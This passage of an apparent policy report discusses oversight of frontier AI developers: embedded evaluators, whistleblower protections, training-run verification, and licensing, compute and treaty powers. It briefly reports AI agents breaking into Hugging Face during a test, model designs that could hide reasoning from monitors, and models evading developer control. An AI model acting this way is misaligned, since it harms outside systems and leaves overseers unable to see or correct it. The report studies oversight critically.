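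There is some evidence that METR will criticise a company that gives it access. In a review published in May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research. Anthropic gave METR more access five months later, so the unfavourable review did not end METR's access in this case.

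But Anthropic could have chosen differently, and a less secure evaluator might not take the chance. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that evaluators who depend on developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom helped draft part of the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July. The bill would have the government license independent organisations to test whether companies meet safety criteria. In September California enacted its own framework for such organisations and a register of AI auditors, which apparently succeed the two 2025 proposals described earlier.

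The size of the team is another weakness. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He says that just reading the internal reports would take most of their time, and that large banks have teams of resident examiners. His criticism applies to any claim that METR has checked the whole company, but six people can investigate a few questions properly if they choose the questions themselves.

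### What staff can report

Employees know where the records are and which official accounts are misleading. They may also learn of a project their employer has hidden from its evaluators. But employees who speak out can lose their careers and a large amount of money.

In 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns publicly. Sherry reports in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* that departing employees who broke broad confidentiality agreements risked losing shares they had already earned.

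California's SB 53 now protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and may not use a contract to stop them. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company who have authority over them or the power to investigate.

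Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and pass reports to directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must meet a demanding standard: it must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

The protection for safety staff may not cover an engineer who runs a data centre and notices an unexplained training run. California's general whistleblower law covers almost any employee, but only for reporting suspected violations of the law, and secretly training a model is usually legal. Neither law gives a general right to take concerns to a journalist or to an evaluator such as METR.

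Federal law has similar gaps. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who confidentially give a trade secret to an official or lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law, but it doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect reports about serious AI security flaws and dangers to the public even where no law had been broken. Employees could complain to the Labor Department and then sue.

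Governments could also pay for information. Scher recommends copying the Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million, so a 30% reward would be $300,000. An AI researcher's shares could easily be worth more than that, so California would need bigger fines or a separate reward fund.

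### The OpenAI dismissals

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its inquiry. The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI punished a leak or the kind of cooperation that outside checks depend on.

The dispute began over the written reasoning that current models produce as they work through a problem. Staff can read this reasoning to see what a model is planning, and OpenAI's investigators used it to understand the breach. Balesni and others wanted companies to agree not to adopt designs that would hide it. On 1 September the technology news site The Information claimed that Astra used a new technique that made the model more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for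 the site's source.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. OpenAI suspected them of leaking secrets about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, who was helping METR with its inquiry. Some of the researchers had exchanged disappearing messages with him on the app Signal. Greenblatt denies being the source of the article.

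OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had disclosed. They also said OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns, and promised to keep working with outside evaluators.

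The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had done wrong. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job", as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). By contrast, Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly reading an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access to it, but the company failed to do so. She admits opening one sensitive message by mistake and says she reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

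The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company can reasonably object to disappearing messages during a leak inquiry, and this company may have findings it cannot publish. But it gave the researchers no written reasons, and at least two of them had been pressing it to change its plans, so their suspicion is understandable too.

Their fear that OpenAI would use the case to shut METR out has not come true. On 22 October OpenAI announced that METR and Redwood had tested its safety systems, and in November it signed four evaluators, including METR. METR has also hired Greenblatt. The effect on other employees is harder to see. In their letter, covered in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They could be right even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, since staff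 who don't know which conversation was forbidden may avoid all such conversations.

SB 53 would probably cover Balesni and Korbak as safety staff. It could protect a warning to their managers about a catastrophic risk, but not their conversations with METR or Greenblatt. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for contact with auditors. This would be an easy improvement and would also help a company identify a real leak.

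### A record of a training run

Employees and evaluators can report only the suspicious activity they notice, but records of the work done on a developer's chips could reveal an undeclared training run they missed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 paper by researchers at RAND and elsewhere, divides the inspectors' task into confirming that the developer's declared work happened as described and confirming that its chips did no large amount of undeclared work.

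For the first part, inspectors could use a method called proof of learning. Its main tool is a hash, a short digital fingerprint of a file. Changing even one number in the file gives a different fingerprint, but nobody can work out the file's contents from it. A check would go roughly like this:

1. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals. It also keeps the data, the code and the random choices used between one checkpoint and the next.
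2. It immediately gives inspectors a hash of each item. From then on it cannot replace an item without changing the hash.
3. After training, the inspectors choose some intervals at random.
4. For each one, the developer loads the starting checkpoint, data and code onto a secure group of chips that both sides trust. The inspectors confirm that the hashes match.
5. They repeat that part of the training and compare the result with the next saved checkpoint.

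If the developer saved 10,000 checkpoints during the 100-day run on 29,000 chips from the previous section, it would have saved one every 14 minutes or so. Repeating 60 of the intervals between checkpoints would need only 0.6% of the original computation, and each would take about a day on a trusted cluster of 290 chips. At one terabyte each, the checkpoints would fill at least 10,000 terabytes, which is expensive but possible for a company that can afford the training run.

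If the developer had falsified 5% of the intervals and rerunning a false one always exposed it, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. In practice, two honest runs of the same program can differ slightly because chips round numbers in different ways, so inspectors have to allow small differences. They also need to be sure that a developer can't construct a false record that passes.

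A valid record shows inspectors which model, data and code the developer used, so they can run safety tests on the right model instead of a harmless substitute. The record does not show whether the tests are any good, or whether the developer was training another model elsewhere.

### Which parts exist?

The paper describes six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use external devices, one recording the data that passes between chips and the other recording physical measurements such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. In principle, any one layer could verify a rule about large-scale AI by itself if fully developed, so a state with all six could tolerate some failures.

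They are at very different stages:

| Part | State in 2025 | Main work left |
|---|---|---|
| Saved checkpoints and hashes | In everyday use | Agreeing what to record |
| Security features inside chips | Some versions are common | Proving what a chip ran, even if its owner or supplier is dishonest |
| Repeating samples of training | Research prototypes | Detecting records built to deceive |
| Taps on the data between chips | Proposal | Finding or building suitable devices, and software to analyse the data |
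| Power meters and similar sensors | Ordinary meters exist | Making the system hard to tamper with, and predicting how much power honest work should use |
| Small clusters that both sides trust | Proposal | Building and guarding them |
| Whistleblowing, interviews, intelligence | In use in other fields | Learning how well they work for AI |

The researchers found a plausible answer to every technical difficulty they identified, but they warn that cheats could probably get round the chip-based layers without substantial further progress. They relied on published work and 18 expert interviews rather than a trial in a working data centre. A government that wanted evidence next year would have to depend mainly on people, not chip-based checks.

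The paper was written for states that don't trust each other. A state checking a company on its own territory would have an easier job, because it could require sensors by law and send its own engineers to install them. But it would still need a way to check the readings. The methods also cover only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

### Looking for undeclared work

Inspectors who know where a developer's chips are could check a random sample of them. For each chip, they would pick a moment, ask what the chip was doing then, and compare the answer with the declared work and with independent readings.

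Suppose a developer has 580,000 chips and uses 5% of them, or 29,000, for an undeclared run. If each check examines one chip, chosen independently at random, and always recognises undeclared work on it, 60 checks have about a 95% chance of catching the run (1 − 0.95^60). At one check a day, inspectors would have an even chance of finding the run within two weeks, well before it finished.

The result depends heavily on those assumptions:

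| Change to the example | Chance of catching it in 60 checks |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| Each check recognises undeclared work only half the time | 78% |
| The work uses 0.5% of the chips instead of 5% | 26% |
| All of it is in one of 20 equal buildings, and inspectors make 20 checks in each of three buildings | 15% |
| The developer always learns of a check in time to stop the work | Close to 0% |
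| The chips are missing from the inspectors' list | 0% |

Inspectors can make up for imperfect checks by doing more of them. If each check were 50% reliable, they would need 119 to get back to 95%. For a project a tenth the size, they would need about 600. That project would have only 2,900 chips and would take nearly three years to do the same amount of training, although a more efficient method could shorten that.

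Extra checks help less when they are not independent. In the example with 20 buildings, inspectors who visit only three would still have a 15% chance of detection even if they made a thousand checks in each. They would do better to spread their checks across all 20 buildings and make both the times and places unpredictable.

False alarms also limit how far these checks can be trusted. If each check wrongly flags honest work 2% of the time, 60 checks of an honest developer have a 70% chance of producing at least one false flag. Inspectors therefore need a second, more careful test before they treat a flag as evidence. They could repeat the work on a trusted cluster or question the people who ran it.

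### Secrets, security and privacy

All three sources require somebody to see things that a developer would prefer to hide. Anthropic withholds details of its model architecture from METR because leaking them would be especially damaging. That is a legitimate commercial concern, and a state should not want criminals or foreign developers to get the details either. But the OpenAI researchers were worried about architecture because a new one could hide a model's reasoning. An evaluator without access to the design could test how much of the reasoning people can read, but might not learn early enough that the company planned to change it.

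Evaluators are also targets for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they obtained no sensitive information, but called both incidents near misses. In February, METR (2026) reported that it sorts confidential material into six levels and limits who can see the most sensitive. Such precautions reduce the damage from a leak, but six evaluators inside every developer would still give spies more people to target.

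Inspectors could check a training run without reading the weights or the data. A program on a trusted cluster could repeat part of the run and report only whether the result matched. The cluster would hold a copy of the weights and data, however, so it would need at least as much protection as the developer's own machines.

Staff privacy is harder to protect with technology. Scher proposes installing monitoring software on researchers' work devices. Outside inspectors would oversee it, and automated analysis would limit what they see. Companies already use similar software to prevent leaks. But a system that records whom each researcher contacts could also identify a whistleblower, and after the phone searches at OpenAI, staff might assume it would be used that way. A law could bar employers from seeing the records and forbid their use in employment disputes. It should probably also exempt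 personal phones from monitoring, since employees need a private way to call a lawyer.

### Using the sources together

Each source could fill some of the others' gaps:

| Source | What it would probably miss | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Work that nobody shows them or that they have no time to examine | A tip from staff; a training run in the chip records that the company did not mention |
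| Staff | A project known to a few loyal people | Unexplained chip use; questions from evaluators |
| Chip records | Small projects, unlisted chips, and dangerous behaviour during declared work | Evaluators' tests; a tip about another site |

The Hugging Face breach shows why chip records would not be enough. The agents broke in during a test that OpenAI had planned, so a perfect record would have shown the right chips doing the declared work. But at least a week before the attack, an embedded evaluator who saw OpenAI's own warnings from May and June could have asked why the tests were continuing.

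By contrast, random checks would have a good chance of finding a secret run on 5% of the chips, even though evaluators would be reading documents about other models and the few people involved might stay silent. A tip could also improve a poor search. In the example with 20 buildings, an employee who named the right one would raise the inspectors' chance of success from 15% to nearly 100%.

However, these sources all depend partly on the developer, which chooses its evaluators, decides what its employees may discuss and keeps the records of its own chips. A developer determined to deceive a government could interfere with all three at once. Officials would therefore want some evidence that the developer never handles, such as sales records from the chip maker and meter readings from the electricity company. They would also want the right to send an inspector they choose, which no American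 law in force gives them.

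## What further powers could constrain developers?

With a right to send inspectors, officials would learn more about a developer but could not stop its work. Five proposals go further: a government could regulate large developers as organisations, license their training or internal use of models, make their supply of computing power depend on compliance, direct or own the developers, or agree with other governments to limit AI development.

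The proposals are easiest to compare on a single case. Suppose a company finds that an unreleased model can break into well-defended networks by itself. The company has no plans to sell the model, but wants its staff to keep using it to find flaws in the company's software and to speed up research. Some of that work is valuable, so strict conditions might be better than a ban. No American law currently gives officials a specific power to impose either.

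| Proposal | Who decides | What triggers action | How a stop would work | What it mainly improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-based regulation | Legislators and a regulator | The developer's size, such as its yearly research spending | Depends on the duties legislators attach | Knowledge |
| Licensing | A licensing agency | A plan to train a model or use it internally | Working without a licence is illegal | Power, and judgement if the agency is expert |
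| Conditional compute access | A regulator, through cloud and chip companies | Failure to show compliance | Suppliers cut off the chips | Power |
| State direction or ownership | Officials, or directors they appoint | A security crisis or a refusal to cooperate | An instruction to the company's managers | Potentially all three |
| International limits | The United States and China jointly | The size of a training run or chip cluster, or the type of research | Pausing the run, closing the site, sanctions or force | Knowledge and power |

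### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Most current rules determine what they cover by the amount of computing that went into a model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating by company instead. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Ball is the former White House adviser who later said that the voluntary reviews of June 2026 had become licensing.

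They argue in part that computing thresholds miss dangerous models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its improvement to reinforcement learning and more thinking time per question. A small version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at coding, although its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP.

The computing used to train a model is also hard to count. Legislators would have to decide whether to include the computing used to generate artificial training data, or a failed run that the developer restarts from a checkpoint. They would also have to decide whether the rules cover a smaller model that uses a more efficient design produced by a regulated model.

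A law could instead apply once a model shows a dangerous ability. But Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that this would give developers a reason not to look for one. The company in the test case knows about its model's cyber skills because it ran the tests. It might have run fewer if a bad result would have brought it under regulation for the first time.

Regulating the whole company also covers dangers that no single model presents. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm badly, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might also create a new danger by connecting a very capable agent with no knowledge of pathogens to a weaker model that has that knowledge.

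In the test case, the company would have to report regularly on whether it had found major new capabilities in any model it was training, storing or using. It would also have to report major decisions made between reports. Officials would therefore learn about the cyber capability even though the company never planned a release, and nobody would have to argue whether the latest version counted as a new model.

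The other duties in the law determine what officials could do next. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe options ranging from disclosure to supervision as strict as that of a nuclear plant, without endorsing a particular one. They say they might disagree with each other about the details.

A spending test would catch laboratories that have large investments but no sales, which American state laws mostly miss. But a project could still cost less than $1 billion. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the 100-day run on 29,000 chips described earlier would cost about $140 million. A small company could pay for that and stay outside the rules. A large company might try to split its spending between subsidiaries, though courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat linked companies as one.

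The paper also considers what happens when models well behind the frontier become dangerous. Its proposed rules would still cover the leading companies but not everyone else with a harmful model. On that problem, the paper says, "we do not have any very good answer".

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would license independent evaluators, comes close to this design. The bill sorts developers into tiers by revenue and development spending, according to BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of the Act's four definitions of a critical safety incident require no harm, compared with one of four in the state laws. Developers would have 72 hours to report such an incident.

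*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would add quarterly disclosures about how far AI had automated a developer's own research. These would help officials notice acceleration that only the company might otherwise know about.

The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), developers would face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. In the test case, the reach of this power would depend largely on the meaning of "deployment". If it meant only giving outsiders access, as it does in the state laws, officials could perhaps stop the company from training the model further but not from using it internally.

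### Licensing training or internal use

A licensing requirement puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has to show that its precautions are adequate before it starts work. Otherwise, officials have to show that the work is dangerous before they can stop it.

A licence to train would not be enough in the test case, because nobody knew what the model could do until the company had trained it. Before training, the agency could have examined the company's security and testing plans, but not the model's cyber capability. The agency would also need to require the company to ask permission to keep using any model that reached a certain level of capability.

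At that point, the agency could set conditions. It might allow a few named employees to use the model on an isolated network to look for flaws in the company's own software, but forbid them to use it for AI research. Conditions fit the case better than a simple yes or no because they keep much of the defensive benefit.

A nuclear plant's operating licence is a better pattern for AI licensing than drug approval, because it covers the operator and comes with continuing inspection. Regulators approve a drug as a product, and its formula then stays the same. An AI model can change every week, so licensing each version would bring back the argument about what counts as new.

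Licensing depends heavily on the agency's judgement. A weak agency would either approve every application or delay them all while it tried to understand them. The Commerce Department's small testing centre could hardly do this work now. Delay would also hurt developers, since a 90-day review would use up much of the lead that any top company has over the others.

President Trump's June order ruled out mandatory licensing, but some senators have since moved towards it. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

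In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed audits before release and continuous testing by government and independent experts, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The audits would not apply to the test case, because the company never intends to release the model, but the continuous testing might.

### Making computing power conditional

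A government could also require companies that sell chips or rent out computing power to refuse to serve any large developer that has not shown it is following the rules. The regulator would decide which developers qualify, and the suppliers would carry out the decision. A bill in the previous U.S. Congress would have put frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing under a single AI Safety Review Office.

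Requiring suppliers to cut off computing services could work quickly against a developer that rents its hardware. Suppliers would also have to know who their large customers were, which would help officials find undeclared projects. But a customer list would not show how dangerous those customers' models are, so officials would need other evidence to judge that.

In the test case, the company already has a finished model that it can run on a few chips. If it owns the chips, no supplier can switch them off. If it rents all its computing from one cloud company, cutting off its access would stop the dangerous model, but also every product the developer's customers use. Officials might hesitate to do that over one research tool. Conditional access therefore makes more sense for penalizing a company that defies an order, or for preventing the next large training run, than for controlling how staff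 use a particular model.

It would also give cloud companies considerable power. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* suggests they could become "quasi-regulators", and cites Amazon's part in the withdrawal of Fable 5. Amazon invests in Anthropic and develops its own models, so it could have a commercial interest in being either lenient or strict. A safer rule would let suppliers report concerns but have a public body decide whether to cut off a customer.

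Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* argues that strict limits on computing could drive development underground and hold back useful research in fields such as climate modelling. Exempting specialised scientific models would partly address the harm to research. The risk of underground development will grow as training becomes more efficient, because smaller projects are easier to hide.

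### Directing or owning the company

Nationalisation usually means that the state takes ownership of a company. Under "soft nationalisation", the company stays private, but the government gains control through a combination of measures such as contracts, security clearances, board seats and limits on whom the company can sell to. The term is loose, since many industries are subject to inspections and reporting duties that nobody calls nationalisation.

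The Cairo Review expects the United States to move through three stages. Officials would first get information about developers' models and computing. They would then get a say over training runs, releases and customers. Finally, they would bring developers into government work, with classified projects, secure sites and priority access to chips and power. A full government takeover would become likely only if these measures failed or a crisis occurred.

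The article lists four events that could speed this up:

- A model crosses a widely recognised threshold of danger, especially if its own developer says it is unsafe to release.
- Officials find out too late about a major training run or a jump in capability.
- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models and demand guaranteed access.
- A foreign breakthrough makes leaders fear that their country is falling behind.

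The company in the test case has just triggered the first of these. With enough control, officials could tell its managers to stop using the model, but they might prefer to move it to a secure site and use it themselves. The Cairo Review mentions reports from early June that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. State control would let officials decide who used a dangerous model, but it would not necessarily end its use.

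Buying shares does not necessarily bring control. The US government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the chip maker Intel and received no seat on its board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. That purchase is the precedent for taking stakes in AI companies. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in June Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were both open to partial public ownership of these companies. In October, Trump said "I might" when asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

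OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake, which would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation it was seeking. Without special rights, the government could not use that stake to order the company to stop using a model, and it would lose money if stopping reduced the company's value. A "golden share", which carries a veto over specified decisions, would give the government more control for far less money.

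A full government takeover of a developer would give officials the most direct power. It would also bring the developer's experts onto the public payroll, though they could resign. But the Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes property, and OpenAI's target valuation alone equals roughly a fifth of a year's federal spending. The government would also own the product it had to regulate, the same conflict of interest that damaged the Atomic Energy Commission.

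China has less need than the United States to take over an AI company, because officials can already influence developers through registration, state contracts, the allocation of computing power and direct instructions. The Cairo Review calls this approach "state steering". According to the Review, China is further from formal nationalisation than many Americans assume, but closer than the United States to working control. The Chinese government might still take over a developer that became indispensable and resisted guidance, or do so if there were a war over Taiwan.

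### An international limit

A national ban could leave the same work to a rival country. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty meant to prevent this. MIRI believes that a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people, would most likely cause a catastrophe if anyone built it with present methods, so the draft aims to prevent one from existing anywhere. Readers who think such a catastrophe is unlikely will find the treaty's limits far too strict.

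MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a treaty with three thresholds for training compute. Developers would have to report any training run above 10^22 FLOP and let inspectors monitor it. The treaty would ban additional training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP, and any training above 10^24 FLOP. About 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, so the last limit would return training runs to their scale before GPT-4.

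Any cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents would have to move to a monitored site. Sixteen chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and roughly match a well-funded university laboratory's cluster. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, they would need about 18 days to reach the reporting threshold and five years to reach the upper limit on training, so a developer who stayed below the cluster limit could not exceed the training limit quickly without linking several clusters. The draft restricts research into such distributed training and research that would greatly reduce the computing needed for advanced AI.

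A council, initially just the United States and China, would govern by unanimous agreement. A technical body would inspect sites and could pause a training run if it found something alarming. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each monitored run, so inspectors from either country could block training in the other. If a country or group kept trying to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions on it and, as a last resort, launch narrowly targeted cyber or military attacks.

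No member could lawfully train the model in the test case, because frontier models need far more than 10^24 FLOP. The answer would be less clear if the company had finished the model before the treaty took effect. The main prohibitions concern superintelligence, new training and certain research. They would probably stop the staff from using the model to develop better AI, but not necessarily from using it to look for software flaws, since the draft was not written as a cybersecurity rule.

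The unanimity rule could also protect a country that cheats. If inspectors accused the United States or China, the council presumably couldn't confirm a violation unless the accused country voted against itself. The draft partly addresses this by letting each country rely on its own intelligence and take protective action, but military action between two nuclear powers is a dangerous way to enforce a limit on computing. A member could also leave with a year's notice, though it would have to help the others ensure that it kept no ability to build superintelligence.

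Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) concede in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the political will for such a treaty does not exist and that advances in AI could make it less effective. MIRI suggests that governments begin with smaller steps, such as tracking chips within their own borders, warning each other about major training runs and opening a secure line between officials. Cantwell has proposed a similar line with China for serious AI incidents. These steps would give each government better information long before either could stop the other's developers.

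### The case against stronger state power

Officials might use these powers to punish a company for reasons unrelated to safety. Judge Rita Lin found that the Trump administration had punished Anthropic for such reasons. If the same officials had controlled the company's training licence, they could have threatened its whole business instead of just its government work, and its executives might have decided not to complain.

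Secrecy would make this kind of abuse hard to detect. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* said in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The publicly known cases are too few to justify "regularly". But ARI wants stronger regulation, so its complaint about secret criteria does not come from opposition to oversight. In The Cairo Review's account of the Fable 5 withdrawal, companies, intelligence agencies and the White House apparently improvised the decision, and it remained unclear who had authority to make it.

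A government also has its own uses for dangerous models. It could stop the company in the test case from using its cyber model, then give the model to government hackers. A state-owned company could not refuse the government the way Anthropic did over surveillance and autonomous weapons. If obedient machines later replaced many soldiers and officials, a leader who controlled the developer would need to persuade fewer people.

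This is a strong argument against ownership and against broad powers that officials can use in secret. It is much weaker against a duty to disclose dangerous capabilities, because the government would learn more without gaining the power to command anything. Even disclosure carries some risk, because officials who learn that a powerful cyber tool exists may want it.

State control could also make rival governments more aggressive. The Cairo Review argues that Chinese analysts already see Anthropic's work with American intelligence agencies as evidence that the state has absorbed the industry, while Americans often assume the same about Chinese laboratories. Each government could then treat the other's safety controls as preparation for war and tighten control over its own developers.

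The harm to innovation is harder to measure. A laboratory that answers to officials could lose its best researchers and work more slowly, which The Cairo Review suggests is one reason Beijing avoids taking companies over. Nobody has tried this with a frontier developer, so the size of the loss is a guess. In the test case, the company clearly lost the ability to use the model to find and repair flaws in its own software while the model was out of use.

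American developers would struggle to move abroad, but their customers could leave more easily. If Washington can suddenly withdraw an American model, a foreign business might choose a Chinese open-weight model that nobody can switch off. The Cairo Review warns that tighter control could therefore help spread models that the United States does not control. This is a prediction rather than a measured trend, but the Fable 5 withdrawal gave foreign customers a good reason to consider switching.

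Refusing to create new powers would not prevent abuse, because officials could still use laws written for other purposes, as they did against Anthropic. A narrow statute could leave officials with less discretion than they have now, provided it also barred them from using those laws in this way.

### Safeguards and their limits

Published criteria would let a developer know in advance what could lead to a stop, and let outsiders see whether officials treated similar companies alike. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* describes such criteria in a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October. Under the bill, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come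 from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control.

Unlike those numbers, "imminent" is unclear. The company in the test case could argue that a model on a secure network, run by careful staff, posed no near-term threat. It might win that argument until the model escaped or someone stole a copy. Fixed criteria could also omit a danger that nobody foresaw when Congress wrote them.

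Courts could stop officials from acting on a grudge. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and no other agency could halt its development, deployment or internal use. Anthropic is not a neutral author, since these limits would have helped it in its disputes with the Pentagon and over Fable 5.

But the draft at least addresses internal use directly. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, though he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

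A judge would still have to rely on experts, and some of their evidence might be secret. Judges may defer too much to officials who cite national security, or demand more proof than anyone can produce before an accident. They also disagree with one another, as they did over Anthropic. Courts can be slow, too, and Lin's final ruling came 177 days after the Pentagon's designation. A court could decide an emergency request much faster, but it would have less evidence.

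Legislators can question officials in private, control an agency's budget and set an expiry date for its powers. The FRONTIER Act would also require Congress's audit office to report every year on whether the evaluators remained independent of the industry. But members of Congress may protect a president of their own party, and AI companies lobby them heavily. An annual report would arrive long after a mistaken order, or a mistaken decision not to issue one. Congress must also be willing to act, but senators left for their pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package.

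Dividing authority would make it harder for one person to misuse it. Under the FRONTIER Act, independent organisations would assess the largest developers, the commerce secretary would issue emergency orders, and the federal attorney general and participating state attorneys general would enforce penalties. Under ARI's blueprint, the government would eventually assign an evaluator for each type of risk, so that a developer could not choose a lenient one. However, the FRONTIER Act would also override state laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, removing some of the powers states could use when the federal government did not act.

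Every extra decision-maker adds delay. Anthropic's draft gives evaluators 72 hours after they finish an assessment to report an imminent danger. The Commerce Department would then have to decide what to do, and a judge would have to hear its request. The hacking at Hugging Face lasted about four days, so a similar attack could be over before the judge ruled.

A temporary order could reduce this problem. Under MIRI's treaty, the head of the technical body could tighten important thresholds in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. A national law could similarly let an official halt a model immediately for a few days while a judge considered the evidence. The law would also need to prevent the official from reissuing the order each time it expired.
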